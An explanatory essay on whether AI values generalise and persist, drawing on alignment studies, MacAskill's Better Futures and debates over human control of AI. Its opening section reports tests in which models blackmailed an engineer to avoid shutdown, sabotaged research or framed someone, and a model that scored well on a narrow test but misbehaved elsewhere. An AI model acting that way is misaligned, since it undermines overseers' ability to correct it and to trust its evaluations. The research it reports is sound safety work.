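In fictional tests studied by Anthropic, its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model could act on its own. The researchers think it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in science fiction often do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

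They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, using tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | How often the model took the unethical option |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
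| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour had little effect by itself, but examples that also gave good reasons had much more. Examples of the AI giving advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, although in the advice examples a person had to make the choice and the AI only talked it through. Before the training, a model facing a shutdown might reason that blackmail was the best way to keep pursuing its goal. Afterwards, one reasoned that the company's leaders had a right to shut it down even though this conflicted with its goal.

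Training a model directly on dilemmas similar to those in a test can improve its score without making it behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test could have thought the two models equally trustworthy.

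In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of a model's responses score well. However, Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The result is therefore weak evidence that a value would survive training that rewarded something else, such as winning customers.

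OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AI behaved worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, whether the documents were about good or bad AI systems made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so both sets of results could be right. OpenAI calls its results early and still hopes that other versions of the method will generalise better.

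Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved towards urgent safety work, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from their words why they did something.

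Successful training in one setting is therefore limited evidence that a value will hold in others. A model might consider animal welfare when a user asks about farming but ignore it when designing a supply chain. This failure could go unnoticed for a long time, because evaluators are unlikely to test for concern about animals in supply chain tasks.

### Would an AI's character survive greater intelligence?

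People who work on AI character hope that a model with good character will behave well in situations its makers never considered. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay first written for Anthropic staff, praises current models highly. It compares what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each want after an idealised process of reflection. The author thinks the choice between them would be close and would probably choose Claude, but is still very worried about future models.

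A language model first learns to predict human writing, and further training draws out a particular character, or persona, from the many it has learned to imitate. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that a model trained with huge amounts of reinforcement learning has learned in a very different way from a person, so we should not expect it to resemble a person who has the same quirks. The essay gives this as one reason to worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

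This might matter for a value such as kindness. Human writing contains many examples of kind people solving ordinary problems, but none of a kind person who thinks far better than any human. If training keeps rewarding cleverer solutions, the model will eventually have no example to follow. Kindness would not necessarily disappear, since the model could correctly extend the pattern from the examples it has. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

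Greater capability might also make a model's values harder to change on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This does not show that any of them would resist retraining, nor do the researchers claim it does. If later models did resist, both their good values and their mistaken ones would last longer.

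### How people and models could reinforce each other

Suppose that many people are fairly sure fish do not suffer, and mention this to a chatbot. The developer trains the next version on these conversations, so it repeats the belief. Its users think they have found an independent source that agrees with them, and become more confident. The version after that learns from their greater confidence, so everyone becomes more certain without any new evidence about whether fish suffer.

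Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop mathematically. One AI system learns from N − 1 people and gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁. Each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and also has some evidence of their own. When a belief travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is less than 1, old opinions fade and the group learns the truth. If it is greater than 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a false answer.

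With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and an opinion keeps about 1.5% of its original influence after going round 20 times. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the same opinion grows to about 45 times its original influence. A small increase in trust can therefore determine whether early opinions disappear or dominate. If they dominate, what people happened to think when they began to rely on AI could have a very persistent effect.

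The formula does not mean that a system with millions of users must lock in their beliefs, because people give each voice less weight as a crowd grows, and they can check facts. An AI system can also learn from sources other than its users. The mathematics applies most clearly to questions with a right answer, such as whether fish feel pain. It is less clear what evidence could correct a belief about a question of value, such as how much that pain matters.

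Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 imaginary people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. In all four political and social debates they tried, the group ended up near one extreme. But the same small OpenAI model played the authority and every group member, so some of the agreement may come from that model's tendencies.

The study measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in real users' messages, using 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. If the feedback loop between models and users exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives, because its makers have trained it on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three updates that could be studied.

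Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred.

The measure also tests the hypothesis only indirectly, because it tracks which ideas people bring up, not what they think of them. Users could raise fewer moral topics and still disagree about those topics as much as before.

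Qiu and colleagues cite many earlier experiments in which chatbots, search tools and AI writing assistants influenced people's opinions. There is less support for the other half of the loop, in which those changed opinions enter the training data and change the next model. Companies with their own chatbots could study this best. Outsiders could at least test the effect on users with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies for some people and not others.

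Personal chatbots would change the loop but not remove it. A shared model could draw all its users towards one view, which would reduce the number of values that reach the later stages of the AI transition. A personal model could instead make each user more certain of the view they already had. This could preserve many values, including bad ones, while making the people who hold them harder to persuade.

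### What outlasts a model

Developers replace their models within months, so a value that exists in only one model will not last long unless it passes to later models or to people.

How long a value lasts in AI systems depends heavily on how each new model acquires it. Suppose a new model appears every six months and learns its values from the last one, with a 95% chance that concern for animals survives each step. The concern then has only a 36% chance of lasting ten years. If every model instead learns from the same document, a failure in one need not affect the next, and the concern can last as long as the document includes it and the training works.

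Anthropic combines the two methods. Its models learn from a document that Claude models helped to write, and Claude also produced much of the training text in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the rate of unethical actions rose from about 1% to 19%. Today's models can therefore do a lot to shape their successors. They could pass on a concern for animals, but also something like Claude's bias towards Anthropic, without anyone deciding that they should.

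A document that sets out an AI system's values is easy to preserve exactly, but it is also easy to rewrite. A company might remove a sentence about animals because a new chief executive dislikes it, a large customer complains or a government demands it. Whether the sentence lasts depends more on the company and the law than on the reliability of training.

Being the first company to adopt a sentence adds little if other companies would soon have adopted it anyway. The exception is if AI systems take on a permanent role in government in the meantime and keep the values they have at the time. The case for working on AI character now is therefore much stronger if one expects such a role soon than if one expects decades of further revisions.

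Values can also reach AI systems through writing unconnected to any developer's plans. Writers of old science fiction were trying to entertain people, yet Kutasov and colleagues think their stories affected how Claude 4 behaved. What people publish about AI and animals today may similarly end up in the training data of future models, including those of companies that never adopt a constitution. This influence could survive the failure of any one company, but it would be hard to direct, because a story about a cruel machine can teach a model how machines behave as well as why cruelty is wrong.

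## How much depends on which values prevail

A sentence about animals in a developer's document could shape AI systems for a million years and still matter little if the future would have been about as good without it. People who argue about lock-in often assume that significance, the worth of the extra time a value gains, is large.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the view that almost any free and prosperous civilisation would be close to the best possible one. They call this view "easy eutopia". A eutopia, or "good place", is a future nearly as good as the best that humanity could achieve. If the view were correct, people could stop worrying about values once they had avoided disaster.

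### A scale for comparing futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill rate futures on a scale where human extinction with no worthwhile successor is 0 and the "best feasible future" is 1. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they could go. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two, so a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Anything above 0.5 counts as "mostly great" and anything above 0.9 as a eutopia.

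The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy and free lives on a restored Earth or beyond it, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Valuing this future below 0.5 on this scale means thinking that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems bizarre, and add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take. But they think common-sense utopia is probably below 0.5.

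### How one mistake could lose most of the value

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or brutal punishments. Often even the victims did not find these practices obviously wrong. People with many different moral views also see a catastrophe in today's world, though they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion can point to the more than 70 million performed each year, and people who care equally about all countries can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

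Greater wealth might end some of these problems, but it would not settle how to treat digital minds, which could vastly outnumber biological people. Their owners might delete or alter them like any other software. Or each mind might get a vote, and their fast-growing population could soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Future people could also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or fill the universe with almost identical lives when variety matters. They might be content with the result, so nothing would prompt them to change it.

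Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several such factors. The scores below are invented.

| | Freedom | Happiness | Variety | Treatment of digital minds | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| One serious error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The error reduces the average by less than a quarter but the product by eight ninths. Small shortfalls also accumulate, and Brobin (2026) points out in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* that ten factors of 0.9 multiply to only about 0.35.

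The essay also models a future's value as the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others reaches only 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them reaches 0.48. Even a fairly lucky civilisation would therefore achieve only about 7% as much as an extremely lucky one.

These figures assume that the factors vary independently. If they all rose and fell together, perhaps because they depended on how carefully people thought before acting, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. It is also doubtful that some factors should be multiplied, since cruelty to digital minds does not make a happy human life worthless. But even if the contributions were added instead, one error could lose most of the value. If digital minds outnumbered people by a thousand to one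 and each mind counted equally, a society that gave people excellent lives and digital minds worthless ones would achieve about 0.1% of what was possible.

### Which moral views make the target narrow

Total utilitarianism measures a future by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so doubling the number of equally happy people doubles the future's value, however many people there already are. On this view, humanity would need to use nearly everything within reach to come close to the best possible future. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

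They would also have to use these resources in almost exactly the best way, if the best uses are far better than nearly all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the value of different uses to be this uneven, because wealth, city sizes and the popularity of books are similarly uneven. Their evidence about experiences is weaker. In one survey, over half of respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense, but people may not be able to compare remembered experiences this precisely.

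Many people would find it absurd to prefer a tiny chance of a vast future to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. One way to avoid this preference is to put an upper limit on value, but whether this works depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can add only a little to an enormous total. If value rises smoothly towards the limit, it rises almost in a straight line over such a small range, so twice as many happy people would still be about twice as good.

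A limit on humanity's own contribution works differently. Suppose that x star systems full of good lives are worth x/(x + 1). Common-sense utopia around one star is then worth 0.5, and no amount of good is worth more than 1. Suppose also that a civilisation fills 10²² star systems with good lives and one with equally bad lives. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, we get almost exactly 1. But if we apply the formula to each separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.5, so the total is about 0.5. Two more bad star systems would reduce the total to about 0.25.

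| View | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| No limit on value | Nearly all resources, put to nearly the best use |
| Limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same in practice |
| Limit on humanity's contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Limit on humanity's contribution, with bad subtracted first | Possibly just one common-sense utopia |

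Only the last view makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On that view, if good and bad lives across millions of galaxies exactly balanced, adding one small utopia around a single star would raise the value of everything from 0 to 0.5. But they are judging which formulas make sense, not counting what people believe, and many people's moral views may not fit any formula.

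Someone unsure which view is right could average the values that common-sense utopia has on each view. Suppose they give equal weight to each of three views, an unlimited one on which it is worth 0.0001 and two limited ones on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly great future. But this calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the difference is larger on the unlimited view and that this view should count for more, though they draw no firm conclusions about how to compare views.

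Even if the target is narrow, some differences between values matter little. If one country's values led to a future worth 0.00001 and another's to a future worth 0.00002, the second would be twice as good, but both would lose nearly all the possible value. The largest gains would come from values that help people find the target, such as a willingness to keep asking what is good. Values that lead to futures worse than extinction could also be highly significant, because a vast and cruel civilisation could score far below 0.

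### Why ultimate aims may matter more after AI

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people with different ultimate aims to disagree more once AI has helped them meet the practical needs they share. It would then matter much more whose aims prevail.

Suppose one group cares only about pleasure and another only about satisfying desires. Today, the second group might think the first group's spending does 90% as much good as its own would, so it would matter little who controlled the money. Once people can design minds, that figure might fall to 1%, and nearly everything would depend on who was in control.

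AI could also remove one way that societies correct moral mistakes. People who suffer injustice can often protest or strike, but designers could make digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy serving others. If this kind of servitude is wrong, people may never discover that unless the designers already care about the question.

### Changing estimates

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this estimate to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments that later appeared in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, and lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them further.

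The main reason for greater optimism is that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that nearly everyone will come to aim at the same excellent future. They think it more realistic that some people will aim at it and trade with the rest, though this could fail in several ways.

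These estimates are personal judgements, but they greatly affect which problem looks larger. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would gain 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. The ratio would be 76 if the 10% were 5%, and 396 if it were 1%. Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, and MacAskill is less confident that people can make much progress on the second.

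### How trade could make the mix of values matter less

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. To see what trade could achieve, suppose the first group has no use for other galaxies, and that without a deal each group gets a share of every galaxy in proportion to its power. The table shows how much of what it wants each group would get.

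| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| No trade, first group has 99% of the power | 99% | 1% |
| No trade, first group has 1% of the power | 1% | 99% |
| Trade, in either case | 100% | Almost 100% |

With trade, the first group takes all of the Milky Way and the second takes the other galaxies. An event that gave one group most of the other's power would then hardly matter, however long its effects lasted, although it would have mattered enormously without trade.

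Trade makes it less important for a value to have many supporters at the AI transition, but it still needs some with influence, because a group with no power has nothing to offer. For example, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, provided this was cheap.

Groups can also trade when one wants resources soon and the other can wait, or when the same resources can serve both. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could create beings that have both. AI systems could search for such deals and make contracts much harder to break.

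Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how large numbers of people could cooperate even if they are mostly selfish. Imagine that a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulated copies of themselves, and values a galaxy of other flourishing lives only a thousandth as much. If they all agree to create flourishing lives instead, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of flourishing lives, which is a thousand times better by their own standards. A dictator with the same preferences who owned all the galaxies would fill them with copies.

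If such agreements work, how much people care about others matters less than what they have in common. People could also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave vast regions of space empty. Each person would prefer to let the others pay, and Forethought thinks governments could solve this more reliably through taxes than people could through voluntary contracts. But people today seem to give roughly the same share of their income to good causes however much good it does. If that continued, cooperation would make each contribution do more good without leading people to contribute more.

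### What could block trade

Trade achieves least when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer environmentalists. If two groups both want every galaxy and each start with half, even a perfect compromise can at most double what each gets. Trade therefore helps views without an upper limit least, and those views also make the target especially narrow.

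Some people might make threats instead of offers. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who cared about animals handed over resources. Their concern would make them easier to exploit, and if they refused, the animals would suffer. Suppose people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats and the rest to do as much good as possible. If good and bad counted equally, the future would still achieve 98% of its potential. If the bad counted 100 times as much, the future would be worse than extinction.

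A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether threats would become less of a problem if there were moral truths and people became better at recognising them. The reply was that many people might still not act on the right moral views. Laws against threats could help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure everyone would accept them or that they would last.

Concentrated power would leave fewer people to trade with. In a discussion of *How to make the future better*, another essay in the series, MacAskill says that a dictator would probably have mistaken moral views, and that nobody else would have anything to bargain with. A commenter feared that competition among many powers could also derail progress in philosophy. Democracies can block trade too, if a majority bans something that matters greatly to a minority.

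Rivals might make a deal before they know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or only one. If each values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. Both would therefore prefer an even split, which would give each 5,000. But a country that later became confident of winning would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and no greater power could stop it. One reader of the proposal also worried that keeping two powers could lead to war and threats as well as trade.

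### Judging values by our own values

An article in Prospect objects that nothing guarantees our present values are right, and gives the slave trade as an example of how wrong people can be. This is a problem for any estimate of significance, because people have to judge possible futures by standards inherited from one particular history. People in a future with very different values might rate their own world as highly as we would rate ours.

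People who share a history can also judge the same change very differently. Until the late nineteenth century, women in the United States had more than four children on average. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if the average had never fallen below four, the country might now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian could therefore see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, while many other people see it as a gain for women's freedom.

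A judgement is safer if it holds under several standards, even though they may not be equally good. A civilisation built on cruelty would be bad according to nearly all moral views. Those views differ sharply about a universe of blissful minds without desires, so it is harder to say whether preventing such a future would be good or bad. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can ask what they would want after careful reflection, but they don't yet know that either.

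### Rejecting the scale or the aim

Some people reject adding up value across the whole future. They may think that one future can be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another, or that outcomes are good only from somebody's point of view. Someone who mainly wants their family and friends to live well, and the distant future not to be terrible, would see far less at stake in who settles other galaxies. MacAskill replies that even people who reject overall goodness need some way to say that a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones. This reply supports comparing extreme cases but is a weak reason to accept a precise scale from 0 to 1.

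Other critics accept the scale but would rather make steady improvements than aim at a best future that humanity will probably miss. They compare society to a ship that people already live on, rather than an expedition to a distant island, and think it makes sense to improve the ship. Moorhouse partly agrees, since it matters how well things go on the way. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also cautions that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren and could be far better than today's world.

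Moorhouse hopes that both approaches will recommend much the same work, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. But they could conflict over a permanent treaty that set modest welfare standards for animals. The treaty would be a clear improvement on factory farming, but it could prevent later generations from adopting something much better.

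## Which current values are most contingent

Of today's values, rules for sharing out space and new wealth and people's willingness to revise their values seem to depend most on what people do before AI takes over most work. The standing of digital minds and the survival of democracy may depend just as much on those actions if values are about to be locked in, but less if reflection or competition would settle them anyway. Human control over AI, freedom to dissent and concern for animals rank somewhat lower. This ranking is a judgement, and parts of it change with one's view of the future.

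To compare values by the same test, suppose that ten thousand capable people spend the next ten years working for one value instead of doing something unrelated. Their work would depend on the value, because different decisions affect each one.

| Value | Decision they would try to influence | Likely carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for animals | Whether developers train AI systems to give weight to animals | AI systems' trained dispositions, animal welfare law |
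| Standing of digital minds | Whether the first laws on digital minds treat them only as property | Property law, companies' habits |
| Democracy and divided power | Who commands the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials | Constitutions, the loyalties of those AI systems |
| Freedom to dissent | Whether governments may use AI to watch and censor everyone | Courts, communication tools that are hard to censor |
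| Rules for sharing out space and new wealth | Whether the first to reach a resource may keep it | Treaties, possession itself |
| Human control over AI | Which decisions still need a person's approval | Law, AI systems trained to accept oversight |
| Willingness to revise one's values | Whether laws and AI systems made during the transition can change later | Expiry dates in laws, AI systems trained to stay uncertain |

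Whether democracy persists depends partly on technical choices about AI. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help someone seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties, or a small group could keep the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design to itself. Governments could reduce these risks by buying military AI from several suppliers, and developers could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup. MacAskill also thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again, though he gives no figures.

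Freedom to dissent has many defenders, and many constitutions protect it, but a written right depends on enforcement. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens a new OpenAI blog on the future of free societies with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain power. If AI systems do the work of police and censors, how developers build them may protect dissenters more than the wording of the right does.

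### When opinion is unformed

A value seems more likely to be contingent if most people have no settled opinion about it, if those it affects cannot speak for themselves, or if a few people will soon decide about it. Any of these signs can be misleading.

Opinion about digital minds has barely begun to form. According to *How to make the future better*, discussion so far has mostly been about whether AI systems are conscious and how to protect their welfare, for example by switching a system off if it asks. Few people have considered whether an AI system could own property, sell its labour or vote. But these questions may need legal answers soon. Companies are already legal persons, and as AI agents do more business there may be economic reasons to give them similar rights.

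Pope Leo XIV (2026) told a meeting on the future of AI that machines are tools and not persons. In this Italian address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, he quoted his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which teaches that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that people who suffer harm might have to "confront a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

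Leo's claim about experience would be false if some AI system turned out to have experiences. His warning about responsibility would still stand, but it is only a reason not to let AI systems take the blame in place of their makers. A state can ban cruelty to dogs without holding dogs legally responsible, and it could protect digital minds in the same way.

Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, treats it as an open question whether AI systems could have moral rights. A church with more than a billion members and a leading AI company have started from different positions, and future laws could follow either. This disagreement is better evidence of contingency than a lack of opinion would be. Hardly anyone in 1800 had a view on speed limits for cars, yet nearly every country now has them, so countries can later agree on an issue that few people once had a view on.

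People have firmer opinions about how AI may affect them locally. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity prices. These answers are weak evidence of how the same people would treat a digital mind. A politician could satisfy many of them by promising cheaper electricity and distant data centres, without taking a position on AI rights.

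### When those affected cannot speak

The neglect of farmed animals is probably not very contingent. Factory farming spread through countries with very different histories and governments, which suggests that this neglect was likely almost anywhere people could profit from it. The mistake can still last for as long as it benefits people, because animals such as chickens cannot sue, strike or vote.

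Protecting chickens, by contrast, depends on people choosing to demand it for them, because chickens cannot demand it themselves. If one group of campaigners gives up, there may be no other. Concern for animals could therefore depend heavily on whether a movement exists but hardly at all on which country leads in AI.

Digital minds might be able to ask for rights, since language models already argue fluently. But MacAskill expects companies to train them not to, so that the companies can go on owning them and keep most of the profit from their work. Every company would have this motive, so it might matter little which one came first, though a law that applied to all of them could change the outcome a lot.

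The division of space will mostly affect people and digital minds who do not exist yet. They have even less chance than chickens to influence the decision, because nobody can observe how they are doing.

### When a few people will decide soon

One person's opinion can matter more when few people decide, but it matters less if the others are likely to agree with each other. If three people vote and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, any one of them has a 50% chance of settling the outcome. With 101 voters, the chance is about 8%. But if two of the three people are each 95% likely to vote yes, the third has less than a 10% chance of settling the outcome.

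AI companies may be in this last position on some questions. Fortune (2026) describes a long-standing fear that AI safety will depend on the incentives and rivalries of the few people who run the leading companies. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a similar case for regulating the most advanced AI. If they agree on regulation, it matters less for that question which of their companies leads.

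Other people still have some influence over the companies. Also in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI if it starts to advance beyond human control, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported. MacAskill expects researchers to lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

The rules for space show all three signs. *How to make the future better* predicts that whoever grabs resources first will probably keep them. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed enough of the solar system could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Existing law does little to prevent this. It is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and as of August 2025 the United States took a very permissive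 view of such uses.

Politicians may not take space settlement seriously until a few years before it begins on a large scale. Until then, there are few relevant experts, which makes them easier to persuade. MacAskill suggests that any new law or treaty on space could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such a clause might meet little opposition now, because few people expect it to matter. For the same reason, governments might not feel bound by it once it did matter.

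### The November 2026 dispute over human control

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to the case for self-driving cars, arguing that if machines make far fewer fatal mistakes than people do, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman also argued that people should keep control of the future.

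Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products as before. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

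Neither Amodei nor his critics defended a general surrender of control. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, but this is a prediction, not a recommendation. If the executives mean what they say, the principle of human control depends little on which of their companies leads.

The line between doing a task and governing is less settled. An AI system's task could be to decide who gets a loan, a hospital bed or parole. If officials hand over thousands of such tasks, AI may end up doing most of the work of government without anyone having voted for it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. People could then keep the legal right to overrule AI but be unable to tell when they should.

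The disagreement may therefore be about which decisions to reserve for people. Amodei has said that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Leo wants effective human oversight of every decision that affects life, freedom or the use of force. A self-driving car can make such decisions when it brakes, so someone who accepts Leo's principle must still say whether approving the car's software in advance is enough oversight. The same question will arise for AI judges and weapons, and early answers could set precedents that last much longer than this dispute.

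### Seven values and four views

Each rating in this table is a judgement of how much of a value's later duration would depend on the ten thousand people's work if the view at the top of the column were true.

| Value | Open now, fixed soon | Reflection decides | Competition decides | Effects fade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for sharing out space and new wealth | High | Medium | High | Medium | The first owners may be impossible to remove |
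| Willingness to revise one's values | High | High | Medium | Low | Other values cannot improve without it |
| Standing of digital minds | High | Low | Low | Low | Opinion is unformed, but owners profit from denying rights |
| Democracy and divided power | High | Low | Low | Low | A single coup could end it, and states may stop needing citizens |
| Freedom to dissent | Medium | High | Medium | Low | It already has many defenders, and reflection depends on it |
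| Human control over AI | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Most AI leaders already endorse it, but people could hardly regain it |
| Concern for animals | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Many people already share it in a general form |

If reflection leads everyone to the same values, people will eventually correct their mistakes about animals and digital minds, and it matters less who governs. But people cannot reflect together if nobody is allowed to question the official view, or if nobody wants to. Freedom to dissent and willingness to revise one's views therefore rate high in that column. Someone who believes that even a dictator would reflect well alone should rate both low.

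The medium rating for human control in the same column is a compromise. Whether humans or AI systems are in control hardly matters if both would reach the same values, but it matters enormously if only humans would converge.

Competition works against values that restrict people while they compete. Owners who treat digital minds well may lose business to owners who don't, and Garfinkel expects automation to remove the conditions that helped democracy spread. Kindness to animals may be more likely to survive, because it will put people at little disadvantage if food can be made more cheaply without farming animals. Rules about space are highly contingent because they affect how much each competitor starts with.

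Most ratings in the column for fading effects are low by definition. The exceptions involve changes that are hard to reverse. A settled star system stays settled even if its owners change their minds, and AI systems that had taken power would be unlikely to give it back. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that anyone could tell which owners would be better.

The first column should count most, even for someone who thinks a lock-in is fairly unlikely, because any gain would last so much longer if values became fixed. The other columns help break ties in the first.

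Part of the ranking holds in every column. Rules for space always rate at least as high as digital minds, democracy, human control and animals, and willingness to revise always rates at least as high as freedom to dissent, digital minds, democracy and animals. Whether rules for space or willingness to revise comes first depends on whether one expects competition or reflection to decide the future. Digital minds rank above animals if values may soon become fixed, but below them if competition decides the future.

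The most contingent value need not be the most important. If digital minds come to vastly outnumber people and their experiences matter as much as ours, each year of treating them fairly could do far more good than a year of upholding any value that affects only humans and animals.

### How much of an effect is left

Suppose that work on one value raises the chance that it lasts a million years by one percentage point. Accounting for each doubt from the different views further reduces the expected gain.

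| Assumption added | Expected years gained |
|---|---|
| None (0.01 × 1,000,000) | 10,000 |
| There is a 50% chance that reflection would give the same result anyway | 5,000 |
| There is a 40% chance that competition decides the remaining cases | 3,000 |
| The lock-in lasts 10,000 years instead of a million | 30 |

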